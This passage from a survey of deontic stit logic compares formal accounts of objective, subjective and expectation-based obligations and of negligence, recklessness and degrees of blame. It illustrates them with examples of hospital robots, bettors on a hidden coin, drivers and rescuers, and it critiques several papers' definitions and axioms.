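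Some of these duties are defeasible, meaning that further information can override them. In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, for example, a physician is about to inject a drug when she learns that the patient is allergic to it and needs a different one.

Suppose that Uma sees Ann running towards the house, guesses why, and hides in the cellar. Uma never learns that her neighbour is ill, so the principle gives her no duty to treat him. If she did wrong, it was by hiding, and that is wrong only if she has a separate duty to let people reach her. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) has a similar gap. It starts from the principle that agents should be excused if they lack the knowledge needed for a task, as when a doctor does not know how to stop a patient's bleeding. As stated, this principle also excuses a doctor who does not know how because she skipped the lecture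 on bleeding.

In *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation*, Grossi, Kooi and colleagues (2021) model how learning a fact can make a conditional duty unconditional. They rank situations by a fixed list of priorities. It is best if the neighbour, Sam, is well, and if he is ill, it is better that he is treated. An agent ought to do φ given ψ if φ holds in all the best ψ-situations that the agent cannot rule out. Before Uma hears Ann's news that Sam is ill, the best situations she cannot rule out are those in which he is well. In some of these nobody treats him, so she has no unconditional duty to treat him, but she already ought to treat him given that he is ill. When Ann shouts the news in the street, Uma can rule out the situations in which Sam is well, and her duty becomes unconditional. They call this step epistemic detachment.

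This describes Uma in the cellar more precisely. She has the conditional duty, its condition is true, and only her knowledge is missing. But the same is true if Uma is asleep, and the logic does not distinguish the two cases. It also does not represent how likely the possibilities are. Even if Uma is almost sure that Sam is ill, the best situations she cannot rule out are those in which he is well, so she still has no unconditional duty to treat him. The *Model Penal Code* is stricter here, since it counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge of a circumstance.

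Cignarale (2026) uses averages instead of the best situations in *From Actions to Obligations*. In his *deontic action model logic*, an agent ought to take the action with the highest expected value, counting all possibilities left open by the agent's knowledge as equally likely. Suppose Alice has to choose between two drugs. The first almost always works, but never if the patient is allergic. The second works 40 per cent of the time, allergy or not. The patient is allergic, and Alice's colleague Bethany knows this but Alice does not. For Alice, the first drug scores 50, the average of 100 and 0, and the second scores 40, so she ought to give the first, even though it will fail. If Bethany tells her about the allergy, the scores become 0 and 40, and she ought to give the second.

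Cignarale concludes that Bethany ought to tell Alice about the allergy. This moves the question of fault from the person who does not know to the person who does, and it often belongs there. But the conclusion depends mainly on a requirement, written into the formula for Bethany's duty, that Alice come to know of the allergy. Before Alice chooses, telling her and keeping quiet appear to have the same expected value for Bethany under the paper's definitions, because Bethany's model leaves open which drug Alice will give. Cignarale also claims that his axioms are sound and complete, but the axiom for negation seems to fail whenever an available action is not optimal.

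### The standard of care and the cost of inquiry

Alice cannot check for the allergy herself. If she could, she would be able to give the first drug to patients without the allergy and the second to those with it, for an average of 70 instead of 50. Checking would therefore be worth up to 20 points to her. This figure assumes that the patient is as likely as not to have the allergy. If the probability of an allergy is q, and q is less than 0.6, checking is worth 40q, which is 0.4 points for an allergy that affects one patient in a hundred. A reasonable doctor might check when it takes a glance at a chart but not when it takes an hour in an emergency. None of the logics discussed here represents the burden of checking, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

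The reasonable-agent relation can be almost anything. If the reasonable agent knows no more than the actual one, Kʳ is the same as K, and negligence becomes knowing recklessness. If the reasonable agent can distinguish every moment and choice from every other, it always knows when a choice does not guarantee safety, and negligence becomes strict liability. Every standard of care lies between these two extremes, and the axioms do not determine which one to use.

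Courts leave the choice to juries and judges, who can draw on how people ordinarily behave. It is not clear whom a robot should be compared with. A careful nurse cannot read every record in the hospital before handing over a pill, while a robot may be able to do so in a second. A robot that reads only the patient's chart has done enough by the standard of a careful nurse, but it may be negligent by the standard of a careful robot because it did not search the records of the patient's previous hospital. Someone has to choose between these standards before Kʳ has a meaning.

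## What an agent ought to do when it is uncertain

The definitions of fault so far take the violation constant V as given, assuming that a body such as a hospital or a legislature has already decided which choices break its rules. Obligations can instead be derived from the value of the possible outcomes. An agent then ought to do whatever its best available choices have in common. Which choices are best depends on whether we judge them by the facts or by what the agent can tell.

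### Choices ranked by their outcomes

Horty based the ought operator that he introduced in 1996 on dominance, an idea from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. The model gives every history a number, its value, which represents how good the history is overall and not how much the agent wants it. Let L and L′ be two choice cells of the same agent at the same moment:

- L′ is *at least as good as* L if no history in L has a higher value than any history in L′.
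- L′ *dominates* L if L′ is at least as good as L, but L is not at least as good as L′.
- A cell is *optimal* if no available cell dominates it.

The *objective ought*, ⊙[a]φ, holds when φ is true on every history in every optimal cell.

Suppose treating the hospital robot's patient safely is worth 10, leaving him untreated is worth 0, and harming him is worth −90. At m1, where he is not allergic, giving the standard drug is certain to bring 10 and dominates the other choices, so the robot objectively ought to give it. At m2, where he is allergic, the drug brings −90, and both withholding treatment and giving the untested substitute dominate it. Neither alternative dominates the other, because the substitute may bring either 10 or −90. The robot therefore objectively ought not to give the drug there, but either alternative is permissible.

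This ordering is too demanding when other agents choose at the same moment. Let the ill traveller choose his seat again while his neighbour decides about the window. He infects the neighbour if they sit together, whether or not the window is open. Avoiding the infection is worth 4 points and fresh air 6:

| | window open | window shut |
|---|---|---|
| sits beside b | 6 | 0 |
| sits far away | 10 | 4 |

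Sitting far away is better whatever the neighbour does, but it does not dominate, because its worst outcome (4) is below the other seat's best (6). Horty therefore refines dominance to compare choices separately for each combination of the other agents' choices. The comparisons are then 10 with 6 and 4 with 0, so sitting far away dominates. The examples below involve only one agent's choice, so both versions give the same results.

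The objective ought is a special case of Broersen's O[a]φ, the obligation at the grade of strict liability. If V is true on exactly the histories outside the optimal cells, O[a]φ means that every choice that does not guarantee φ is suboptimal, so every optimal choice guarantees φ. An agent with finitely many choices always has an optimal one, so ◇¬[a]V is true. This rules out moments at which every choice is a violation and everything is obligatory.

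### Three bets on a hidden coin

Horty devised three puzzles against the idea that K⊙[a]φ, "the agent knows that it objectively ought to see to it that φ", describes the obligations on which an uncertain agent should act. In the version in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, a coin lies hidden on a table, and a bettor can bet heads, bet tails or refrain. A correct bet pays 10 euros and a wrong one nothing. The puzzles differ only in what she gets for refraining. The value of each history is her payoff in it.

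- **Refraining pays 5.** If the coin lies heads up, betting heads is the only optimal choice, and if it lies tails up, betting tails is. She gambles in either case, so she knows that she objectively ought to gamble. But a bet may leave her with nothing, while refraining gets her 5 euros for certain.
- **Refraining pays 10.** She should refrain, since this gets her as much as a correct bet without the risk. But the correct bet is optimal too, so it is false that she objectively ought to refrain, and she cannot know a falsehood.
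- **Refraining pays nothing.** However the coin lies, the only optimal choice is the winning bet, so she knows that she objectively ought to win. This does not help her choose a bet. She has no way of winning knowingly, so ◇K[a]W is false, where W is "she wins".

Putting K inside the obligation solves only the last puzzle. The formula ⊙[a]KW is false because she does not know that her bet will win, even when it does. But she always knows whether she is gambling, so she is still obliged to gamble knowingly when refraining pays 5, and still not obliged to refrain knowingly when it pays 10.

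### Choices ranked by what the agent can tell

Horty's solution uses the action types that Horty and Pacuit added to stit models. He ranks types such as "bet heads" across the moments that the agent cannot tell apart. One type is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well at each of these moments. The agent ought to bring about whatever every optimal type guarantees at all of these moments.

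When refraining pays 10, there are six histories:

| | coin heads up | coin tails up |
|---|---|---|
| bets heads | h1: 10 | h4: 0 |
| bets tails | h2: 0 | h5: 10 |
| refrains | h3: 10 | h6: 10 |

Each row is a type. Refraining does as well as betting heads if the coin lies heads up and better if it lies tails up, so it dominates betting heads. It likewise dominates betting tails. Refraining is therefore the only optimal type, and the bettor ought to refrain.

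Broersen and Ramírez Abarca reach the same result without types. In their model the bettor knows what she is doing but not how the coin lies, so she cannot tell h1 from h4, h2 from h5, or h3 from h6. They define the *epistemic cluster* of a choice cell at a moment as the set of histories through that moment that the agent cannot tell from those in the cell. Suppose that the coin in fact lies heads up:

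1. The choice cells are {h1}, {h2} and {h3}. Their clusters at the other moment, where the coin lies tails up, are {h4}, {h5} and {h6}.
2. Refraining is at least as good as betting heads at both moments, since h3 is worth as much as h1, and h6 is worth more than h4.
3. Betting heads is not at least as good as refraining, since h4 is worth less than h6. Refraining therefore *subjectively dominates* betting heads, and likewise betting tails.
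4. {h3} is the only subjectively optimal cell. The bettor does not gamble on h3 or on h6, so she subjectively ought to refrain.

The *subjective ought*, ⊙ˢ[a]φ, holds when φ is true throughout the clusters of every subjectively optimal cell, at every moment that agent a cannot distinguish from the present one.

When refraining pays 5, each choice does better than each of the others at one of the two moments, so none dominates another, and the bettor has no subjective obligation either to gamble or to refrain. When refraining pays nothing, she has no subjective obligation to win, because either bet may lose. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* mistakenly lists refraining as subjectively optimal in this puzzle too. Either bet dominates refraining, so by the paper's own definition she subjectively ought to gamble, which is sensible since she has nothing to lose.

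The axioms of the logic include these principles:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⊙ˢ[a]φ → ◇Kφ | The agent subjectively ought to do only what it can do knowingly. |
| ⊙ˢ[a]φ → K□⊙ˢ[a]φ | If the agent has a subjective obligation, it knows that it has it whatever it chooses. |
| K□φ → ⊙ˢ[a]φ | Whatever the agent knows to be inevitable is subjectively obligatory. |

The models satisfy the own-action condition, under which an agent knows no more than its own choice guarantees, so ◇Kφ amounts to ◇K[a]φ. The first principle holds because if φ is subjectively obligatory, it is true throughout the clusters of every subjectively optimal choice, and so at every index the agent cannot rule out when it makes that choice. An agent that makes such a choice therefore sees to φ knowingly.

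Objective and subjective oughts do not imply each other. When refraining pays nothing, the bettor objectively ought to win, but she has no subjective obligation to do so. When refraining pays 10, she subjectively ought to refrain, though not objectively. An agent that violates only an objective ought can plead ignorance, but one that violates a subjective ought cannot, because an agent always knows its subjective obligations.

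The subjective ought also matches one of Broersen's operators. If the constant V marks the choices that are not subjectively optimal, ⊙ˢ[a]φ is equivalent to OK[a]φ, an obligation that an agent can fulfil only by knowingly guaranteeing φ. Because the two oughts use different constants, Broersen's implication from OK[a]φ to O[a]φ does not carry over to them.

*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* gives two technical reasons for avoiding action types, apart from the dispute over whether ability requires them. First, Horty's knowledge operator is an S5 operator only if uncertainty holds between whole moments. Second, his models must make the same action types available at all moments that an agent cannot tell apart, and expressing this requirement would take infinitely many axioms. With clusters, the single axiom ◇Kφ → K◇φ replaces them.

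The paper proves that its axioms are sound and complete, though for models with two value functions, one for each ought. It describes the second function as a technical device without a philosophical basis. In such a model, the two oughts can differ even when the agent is certain of all the relevant facts, because they use different values.

### What "can" means in "ought implies can"

The principle that an agent ought to do only what it can do knowingly is a strict form of "ought implies can". The ten readings that van Berkel and Lyon distinguish, in a paper they originally wrote for a 2020 conference, do not mention knowledge. Here Oφ means "it ought to be the case for agent a that φ":

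| Ought implies | Formula |
|---|---|
| logical possibility | Oφ → ¬O¬φ |
| actual possibility | Oφ → ◇φ |
| ability | Oφ → ◇[a]φ |
| violability | Oφ → ◇¬φ |
| refrainability | Oφ → ◇[a]¬[a]φ |
| opportunity | Oφ → (◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) |
| ability and opportunity | Oφ → (◇[a]φ ∧ ◇¬φ) |
| control | Oφ → (◇[a]φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ) |
| normative possibility | Oφ → O◇φ |
| normative ability | Oφ → O◇[a]φ |

Actual possibility is a very weak requirement, since an eclipse of the moon may be possible without being anybody's duty. Horty's objective ought satisfies the stronger requirement of ability, but it still allows duties to see to tautologies. Violability, the requirement that a duty can be violated, excludes these. In standard deontic logic every tautology is obligatory, so one cannot simply add violability as an axiom. Van Berkel and Lyon instead define a new obligation, Oφ ∧ ◇¬φ, which includes violability.

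Control is too strong a condition for a theory of fault. At m1 the robot may harm its patient by giving him the substitute, but none of its choices makes harm certain. Under the control reading, it therefore has no duty to keep him unharmed, and nobody could blame it for giving the substitute. Many reckless agents can likewise risk a harm but cannot guarantee it. Refrainability requires only that the agent have a choice that does not guarantee φ, and giving the substitute is such a choice.

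A doctor who does not know how to stop a patient's bleeding might still stop it by luck. The ability reading therefore leaves her duty in place, while the subjective ought releases her from it, even if she skipped the lecture on bleeding. One could combine normative ability with knowledge and require Oφ → O◇K[a]φ. She would then keep the duty to stop the bleeding and also ought to be able to do it knowingly. This is closer to how people judge a doctor who failed to learn her job, but it gives up the idea that obligations always guide the choice at hand.

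### Risks that dominance cannot rank

Subjective dominance requires one choice to do at least as well as another at every moment the agent cannot rule out. Risky choices seldom meet this test. A robot that has not read the chart cannot rule out m1, where the drug is best, or m2, where withholding treatment is better. The substitute may turn out better or worse than withholding at either moment. All three choices are subjectively optimal, so the robot has no subjective obligation to prefer any of them. This holds whether one patient in a million is allergic or nine in ten are.

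Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add probabilities to deal with such cases. Their example comes from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic will kill him unless his stomach has been empty for at least eight hours. He ate an hour before he was admitted, but his chart gives the wrong time. The doctor gives the anaesthetic and he dies. The histories have these values:

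| | empty stomach | full stomach |
|---|---|---|
| gives the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 |
| refuses | 0 | 0 |

The stomach is in fact full, so the doctor objectively ought to refuse. She has no subjective obligation either way, because neither choice dominates the other.

The new operator weighs the outcomes by how likely the agent thinks they are. Let I(L) be the set of indices that the agent cannot rule out when it chooses the cell L, and let P be its probabilities. The *expected utility* of L is a sum over all the indices m/h in I(L):

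EU(L) = Σ P(m/h | I(L)) × Value(h)

The *doxastic ought*, ⊙ᴮ[a]φ ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"), holds when φ is true throughout the clusters of every choice with the highest expected utility.

The doctor thinks an empty stomach is nine times as likely as a full one. Given her beliefs, giving the anaesthetic scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and refusing scores 0. She doxastically ought to give it, and she knows this. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen conclude that she has, in principle, a good reason to be excused for the death.

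The excuse depends on the values assigned to the outcomes as much as on her beliefs. Here a death is worth −1, only as far below refusing as a successful anaesthetic is above it. If a death is worth −99 instead, giving the anaesthetic scores 0.9 − 9.9 = −9, and she ought to refuse unless she is more than 99 per cent sure that the stomach is empty. The excuse also requires her beliefs to be reasonable, as they are if she relied on the chart. The definition does not require this, so a doctor who was just as confident without having looked at the chart would have the same doxastic obligation.

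Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take conditional probability as basic instead of deriving it from ordinary probability. The usual definition involves dividing by the probability of the new information, which is impossible if that probability is zero. Suppose a doctor completely trusts a chart that says her patient has not eaten, and then learns that the patient has. With the usual definition, the model could not describe what she should now believe.

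A drawback of the formula is that it can favour an option that is worse in every case, because its probabilities depend on the choice itself. Suppose that drug A scores 10 and drug B scores 8 for robust patients, while A scores 3 and B scores 1 for frail ones. A robot knows that it usually gives A to frail patients and B to robust ones, so it takes its own choice as evidence about the patient. If it gives A, it is 90 per cent sure that the patient is frail, and if it gives B, it is 90 per cent sure that he is robust. A then scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7, and B scores 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3. The robot therefore doxastically ought to give B, although A is better for every patient.

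Ramírez Abarca and Broersen note that a subjective ought does not imply the corresponding doxastic ought. A modeller can make the implication hold by requiring that each moment have the same probability whatever the agent chooses. They also report that their logic has a sound and complete set of axioms and is decidable, meaning that a procedure can determine whether any given formula is valid.

### Substantial and unjustifiable risks

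The condition for knowing recklessness, K¬[a]φ, contains no measure of how likely a choice is to cause harm, so it cannot express the *Model Penal Code*'s requirement of a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

Expected utility takes the likelihood into account. Consider two hospitals whose robots have not read the patient's chart, with the same values as before (10 for safe treatment, 0 for none, −90 for harm):

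| Probability of harm | drug | substitute | withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% from the drug, 1% from the substitute | −10 | 9 | 0 |
| 1% from the drug, 20% from the substitute | 9 | −10 | 0 |

In the first hospital, the robot should give the substitute, and the drug is a bad gamble. But the condition K¬[a]φ rules out the substitute and not the drug. It gives the right answer only in the second hospital, where it does so by accident.

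The papers on these oughts do not define recklessness, but their tools suggest a definition. An agent recklessly causes harm if harm occurs and, when it chose:

- it gave harm at least a certain probability, say 5 per cent (the risk was substantial), and
- another available choice had a higher expected utility (the risk was unjustifiable).

The risk must be both substantial and unjustified. A surgeon whose patient will otherwise die may accept a 30 per cent risk of killing him, which is substantial but justified. A one-in-a-billion risk taken for no benefit is unjustified but not substantial. How far a choice falls short of the best one could also measure how grossly the agent departed from proper conduct. In the first hospital, giving the drug falls 19 points short.

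Unlike Broersen's condition ¬K[a]φ, this definition does not become equivalent to strict liability when actual harm is required. If the drug harms a patient in the second hospital, the robot has caused harm without being reckless.

This definition must use the agent's own probabilities, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. It must not use the agent's own values, because an agent that cared nothing for its patients could then justify any risk to them. Even the agent's own probability may not represent awareness, since an agent can have information that makes an allergy likely and never think about it.

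Suppose that a robot in the first hospital never considers allergies and gives them probability 0. The drug then has an expected value of 10 by the robot's probabilities, so the robot doxastically ought to give it. With a reasonable agent's probabilities, the expected value is −10. A robot that harms a patient in this way is negligent but not reckless. This analysis also covers allergic patients with blank charts, whom the condition Kʳ¬[a]φ did not cover. It can account for the time spent checking by assigning a lower value to histories on which the robot checks the chart. Someone still has to supply the values, the threshold and the reasonable probabilities.

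### Knowing how to comply

The oughts discussed so far apply to a single choice, but many rules prescribe a series of actions. Areces, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *A Deontic Logic of Knowingly Complying*, model an agent's uncertainty as uncertainty between *plans*, which are finite sequences of actions. Their models have these parts:

- a set of states, with arrows showing which actions can lead from one state to another
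- a set of legal plans
- for each agent, a division of the plans it is aware of into groups, with no difference between the plans in a group as far as the agent can tell.

A plan is *strongly executable* in a state if an agent who starts it there can never get stuck partway. Areces and colleagues define two operators. N(ψ, φ) means that some legal plan is strongly executable in every state where ψ holds and always leads from those states to φ. Kc(ψ, φ), "the agent knowingly complies", means that every plan in one of the agent's groups is legal and meets the same two conditions.

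They illustrate this with a fire drill. In two legal plans, an employee sounds the alarm, leaves by the stairs or the ramp, and calls the fire brigade. Doing the same by lift is illegal, and it is not strongly executable because the lift may stop. An employee who has taken a safety course groups the stairs with the ramp and separates them from the lift. A colleague who has not taken the course considers all three equally good ways of leaving. Only the trained employee knowingly complies with the rules for reaching safety, even if the colleague happens to take the stairs.

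Areces and colleagues chose this narrow language because richer logics of agency are hard to compute with, and some versions of stit logic are undecidable. Their axiom system is sound and strongly complete, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises, even an infinite one, can be proved from it. Deciding whether a formula can be true in some model is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. Checking whether a formula is true in a given model takes only polynomial time. They also add an operator for what agents can do regardless of the rules. The extended logic has a complete axiom system too, but its exact complexity is an open problem.

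The operator Kc captures ignorance of procedures better than ignorance of facts. Let ψ be "the patient is ill and not allergic", and suppose that giving such a patient the standard drug is legal. The robot can distinguish this one-step plan from every other, and the plan always works when ψ is true, so Kc(ψ, "the patient is safely treated") holds. It holds even if the robot has not read the chart, because the definition does not require the agent to know whether ψ is true. A Kc formula also has the same truth value in every state of the model. It can therefore express that the robot knows a lawful way to treat patients without the allergy, but not that the robot knew what it was doing when it gave the drug to a particular patient.

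## From grades of fault to degrees of blame

How much blame people deserve depends not only on what they knew but also on what they were trying to achieve, whether they could have acted differently and what they ought to have done. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca 2023) combines these factors in one stit logic. The logic has operators for knowledge, for the objective ought, which depends on the facts, and for the subjective ought, which depends on what the agent can tell. It adds an operator I for intention.

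### Six kinds of responsibility

Ramírez Abarca takes three categories of responsibility from Broersen. An agent is *causally* responsible for an outcome that it brings about, *informationally* responsible if it does so knowingly, and *motivationally* responsible if it does so both knowingly and intentionally. Each category has an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions:

| | Active (contribution) | Passive (omission) |
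|---|---|---|
| Causal | [a]φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ |
| Informational | K[a]φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ | φ ∧ K¬[a]¬φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ |
| Motivational | K[a]φ ∧ I[a]φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ | φ ∧ K¬[a]¬φ ∧ I¬[a]¬φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ |

The last condition in each formula requires that the agent could have prevented φ. For causal responsibility, one of the agent's choices must guarantee ¬φ. For the other two categories, the agent must be able to guarantee ¬φ knowingly. The deliberative stit requires only that φ fails on some history.

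An agent can "omit" in this sense while acting, since ¬[a]¬φ means only that the agent's choice leaves φ possible. Suppose the hospital robot gives its patient the untested substitute when it could have withheld treatment, and the substitute harms him. The robot's responsibility is passive because its choice did not make harm certain, and informational because it knew that its choice left harm possible and that withholding treatment would have ruled it out. These are Broersen's conditions for violating an obligation "knowingly recklessly", plus the requirements that harm occurs and that the agent had a choice it knew to be safe.

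Motivational responsibility implies informational responsibility, which implies causal responsibility. Within each category, the active form implies the passive one.

### Intentions as sets of possibilities

Ramírez Abarca motivates the logic with a murder trial in Texas. A driver ran over and killed a traffic officer who was holding up a stop sign while schoolchildren crossed the road. In the simplest model of the case, the driver can drive on (history h1) or stop (h2) at moment m, and she knows which she is doing. The proposition k, "the officer dies", is true only on h1.

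Her intentions are defined on her *ex ante information set*, which contains every index she cannot rule out before taking her own choice into account. Here these are m/h1 and m/h2. A *topology* on this set is a collection of its subsets that includes the empty set, the whole set, the intersection of any two of its members and the union of any number of them. Each non-empty member represents an intention she has as she acts, and Iφ is true if φ holds throughout at least one non-empty member.

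If the driver wants to kill the officer, her topology consists of the empty set, {m/h1} and the whole set. Since k holds throughout {m/h1}, both Ik and I[a]k are true. On h1 she also kills him knowingly and could knowingly have stopped, so she is motivationally responsible. On h2 she has the same intention but does not carry it out. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) defined active motivational responsibility as I[a]φ alone, which would make her responsible on h2 for a death that does not occur. The 2023 formula avoids this by also requiring K[a]φ.

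Intending an outcome also differs from intending to bring it about. Suppose that in some history h3 the driver stops but another car hits the officer. If {m/h3} replaces {m/h1} in her topology, Ik is true and I[a]k is false, which means that she wants the officer dead but does not want to kill him herself.

Any two non-empty members of the topology must also overlap, so an agent cannot intend both φ and ¬φ. The topology must be the same throughout the ex ante information set, so agents always know what they intend.

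Because the whole set is always a member, agents intend everything they know to be inevitable: □Kφ → Iφ. The man thrown off a building therefore counts as intending to kill the person he is about to land on. Ramírez Abarca excludes such cases by defining *deliberative* intention as Iφ ∧ ¬□Kφ.

### Purpose and foreseen side effects

The new operator allows a definition of the grade that Broersen left out. In Ramírez Abarca's proposal, an agent brings about φ *knowingly* if K[a]φ is true, and *purposely* if I[a]φ is true as well. Both definitions also require the agent to know that it ought to avoid φ, so ignorance of the duty is an excuse, which it generally is not under the *Model Penal Code*.

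These definitions do not separate the two grades in the standard case. The contractor who blows up a warehouse to clear the site, certain that the blast will kill the man asleep inside, kills knowingly but not purposely. In the logic, an intention is a set of indices. If the contractor knows before choosing that any blast will kill the man, every set of indices at which he sets off the blast is also a set at which he kills him. By intending the blast, he therefore intends the death:

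(□K(φ → ψ) ∧ Iφ) → Iψ

Philosophers call this the side-effect problem. Their usual example is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this will hurt, but does not intend the pain. Ramírez Abarca accepts the formula for perfect reasoners. He doubts that someone who is absolutely certain of the pain can intend the filling without intending the pain. But the Code's distinction between purpose and knowledge assumes that people can. Deliberative intention doesn't help, because the contractor knows that the man will live if there is no blast.

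A modeller can distinguish the grades by giving the contractor only the broader intention that the site be cleared. If a crew could take the building down by hand, this intention includes indices at which the man lives. But on this model the contractor does not intend the explosion he sets off, which is hard to believe.

The passive formula for motivational responsibility has a different fault. I¬[a]¬φ means that the agent intends a choice that leaves φ possible, and an agent can intend such a choice without intending φ. A robot that gives its patient the substitute intends a choice that leaves harm possible. If the substitute harms him, the robot is motivationally responsible under this formula, even if it gave the substitute solely to cure him.

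Ramírez Abarca also suggests formulas for the lower grades. For recklessness, the agent must do something, θ, that is bound to lead to φ, and must satisfy B◇([a]θ → φ), where B stands for belief. The second condition is meant to express awareness of the danger, but a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Anyone who believes they could refrain from θ therefore satisfies the condition, including the traveller who does not know he is ill but believes he could sit elsewhere. Replacing the conditional with [a]θ ∧ φ would be closer to the intended meaning. Negligence requires that a reasonable agent would have known that θ leads to φ. This is harder to satisfy than the condition Kʳ¬[a]φ, under which the reasonable agent need only know that the choice does not guarantee safety.

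### Four levels of blame

Responsibility for an outcome deserves blame only if the agent ought to have done something else. Let φ now be what the agent may have been obliged to bring about. Ramírez Abarca distinguishes four levels, with blame for failing to bring about φ decreasing from the first to the last:

| Level | Oughts that apply to φ | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | objective and subjective | A driver sees children on the crossing and does not stop. |
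| 2 | subjective only | A bettor is sure of 10 euros if she refrains, but bets and wins nothing. |
| 3 | objective only | Rescuers block neither of two flooding shafts, and one miner drowns. |
| 4 | neither | Somebody leaves a footprint on a busy road. |

The rescuers know that ten miners are in one of the two shafts, but not which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers objectively ought to block a shaft, but they have no subjective obligation to do so, and their ignorance is a good excuse for not doing so. The bettor's excuse, that her bet might have paid as much as refraining, is weaker because she knew her subjective obligation.

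Within a level, blame is low if the agent is only causally responsible, middle if it is also informationally responsible, and high if it is motivationally responsible too. Ramírez Abarca illustrates these degrees with three versions of the driver's case, all of which he places at level 1:

- **High:** She sees the children and drives on intentionally.
- **Middle:** A terrorist in the car threatens to shoot her family unless she drives on. She does so knowingly, but, on his description, unintentionally.
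- **Low:** A terrorist has hacked the car so that the brake pedal accelerates it. She tries to stop and speeds up instead.

The second version is doubtful, because people who give in to a threat usually intend to do what it demands. If the driver intends to drive on to save her family, and knows that this will kill the officer, the logic implies that she also intends his death, so her blame would be high. She counts as less blameworthy only because the model leaves out her intention to obey.

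The third version seems to belong at level 3. A subjective obligation to stop requires that the driver can *knowingly* stop, and Ramírez Abarca assumes that she could use the handbrake. But if the handbrake stops the car however the pedals are connected, using it subjectively dominates pressing the brake pedal. Any driver who cannot rule out sabotage would then have a duty to use the handbrake, and would know it. Without a handbrake, the driver objectively ought to stop, and could do so by pressing the accelerator, but she has no subjective obligation to stop. She is causally responsible but has a good excuse.

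The levels and degrees do not form a single scale. Ramírez Abarca compares levels only for a fixed kind of responsibility, and he leaves open some comparisons between active and passive forms. In one example, a gambler can win for certain by forfeiting a bet, but he thinks forfeiting is cowardly, so he plays and loses. In another version, somebody forces him to leave the table, so he knowingly loses. The first gambler has a high degree of blame for an omission and the second has a middle degree for a contribution, but Ramírez Abarca notes that some people would blame the second more.

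Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also include the doxastic ought, which is based on expected utility, and so have eight combinations of oughts instead of four. In the thesis, the rescuers hear what they take to be voices from shaft A and become 91 per cent sure that the miners are there. Blocking A then saves 9.1 miners on average, slightly more than the nine they would save by blocking neither. If they block A and the miners are in B, all ten die, but the rescuers are less blameworthy than if they had blocked A without such a reason.

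Ramírez Abarca proves that his axioms are sound. Whether they are complete, so that every valid formula is provable, was still open in 2023, as was whether the logic is decidable. His completeness theorem, like the earlier one for the two oughts alone, covers only models with two value functions, and it requires dropping this axiom:

⊙ˢ[a]φ → ¬⊙[a]¬φ

Under the axiom, an agent never subjectively ought to do what it objectively ought to prevent. The completeness theorem therefore applies to a logic in which a driver can violate one duty by stopping and another by driving on.

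### When the agent could not have prevented the harm

Ramírez Abarca requires that the agent could have prevented the outcome, and he calls this a policy of *leniency on blameworthy agents*. He illustrates it with a gambler who forfeits a bet on a hidden coin when only a correct bet pays anything. The gambler knows that he is losing, but he could not have won knowingly, so he is not informationally responsible for the loss.

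The policy can also excuse much worse conduct. Let φ be "the patient will be harmed", and suppose the robot has read the chart and knows that the standard drug is certain to harm this patient. It cannot withhold treatment, but the substitute would probably be safe. The robot gives the standard drug anyway. None of its choices guaranteed safety, so ◇[a]¬φ is false and the robot is not responsible for the harm in any of the six senses. It is responsible for giving the drug, since it could knowingly have avoided that, but the complaint is that it harmed the patient.

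One of Broersen's definitions of a voluntary act, K[a]φ ∧ K¬□φ, gives a better result. Its second conjunct requires only that the agent know the outcome is not inevitable, as both the gambler and the robot do. Ramírez Abarca chose the stronger conditions mainly to make active responsibility imply passive responsibility, but this implication still holds if K¬□φ replaces ◇K[a]¬φ in both informational formulas. He encourages readers to try other conditions and mentions some weaker ones.

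Even the weaker condition presupposes the *principle of alternate possibilities*, according to which people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued against this principle in 1969, with examples now known as Frankfurt cases. In a version with the driver, a terrorist has secretly installed a device that will take over the car if she starts to brake. She wants to kill the officer, so she never brakes and the device remains idle. The officer's death was inevitable, so □k is true and K¬□k is false. But on Frankfurt's view the device does not excuse her, because it had no influence on what she did.

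One reply is to blame her for not trying to brake, since she could have tried. She cannot tell her car from an ordinary one, in which braking would save the officer, so she subjectively ought to try. With the device installed, trying would not affect whether the officer lives, so she has no objective obligation to try. Her failure to try is therefore at level 2, and her blame for it is high. But this does not make her responsible for the officer's death, which is what Frankfurt's argument is about.

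The logic can hold the driver responsible for the death only if it doesn't require that the death was avoidable. The 2022 formulas don't require this, but they also make the falling man responsible, both informationally and motivationally, for the person he lands on. Broersen's other definition of a voluntary act, K[a]φ ∧ ¬K□φ, distinguishes the two cases, because the falling man knows that the death is inevitable and the driver, who doesn't know about the device, does not. The blame levels would need changing too, because both oughts imply that the agent can do what it ought to do. The driver therefore had no obligation to prevent the death, and it falls under level 4.

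### The same robot under four theories

Three other accounts combine action, knowledge and alternatives differently. In their 2014 logic of responsibility, Emiliano Lorini, Dominique Longin and Eunate Mayor study how people attribute responsibility to themselves and others, for example when they feel guilt or pride. Ramírez Abarca follows them in basing responsibility on deliberative agency. Active responsibility then means that the agent's choice guaranteed an outcome that was not inevitable ([a]φ ∧ ¬□φ).

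*An Epistemic Logic of Blameworthiness* (Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao, 2020) defines blame for individuals and groups in games with imperfect information. An agent is to blame for φ if φ occurs and the agent knew how to prevent it. For a single agent, this corresponds to the stit formula φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ.

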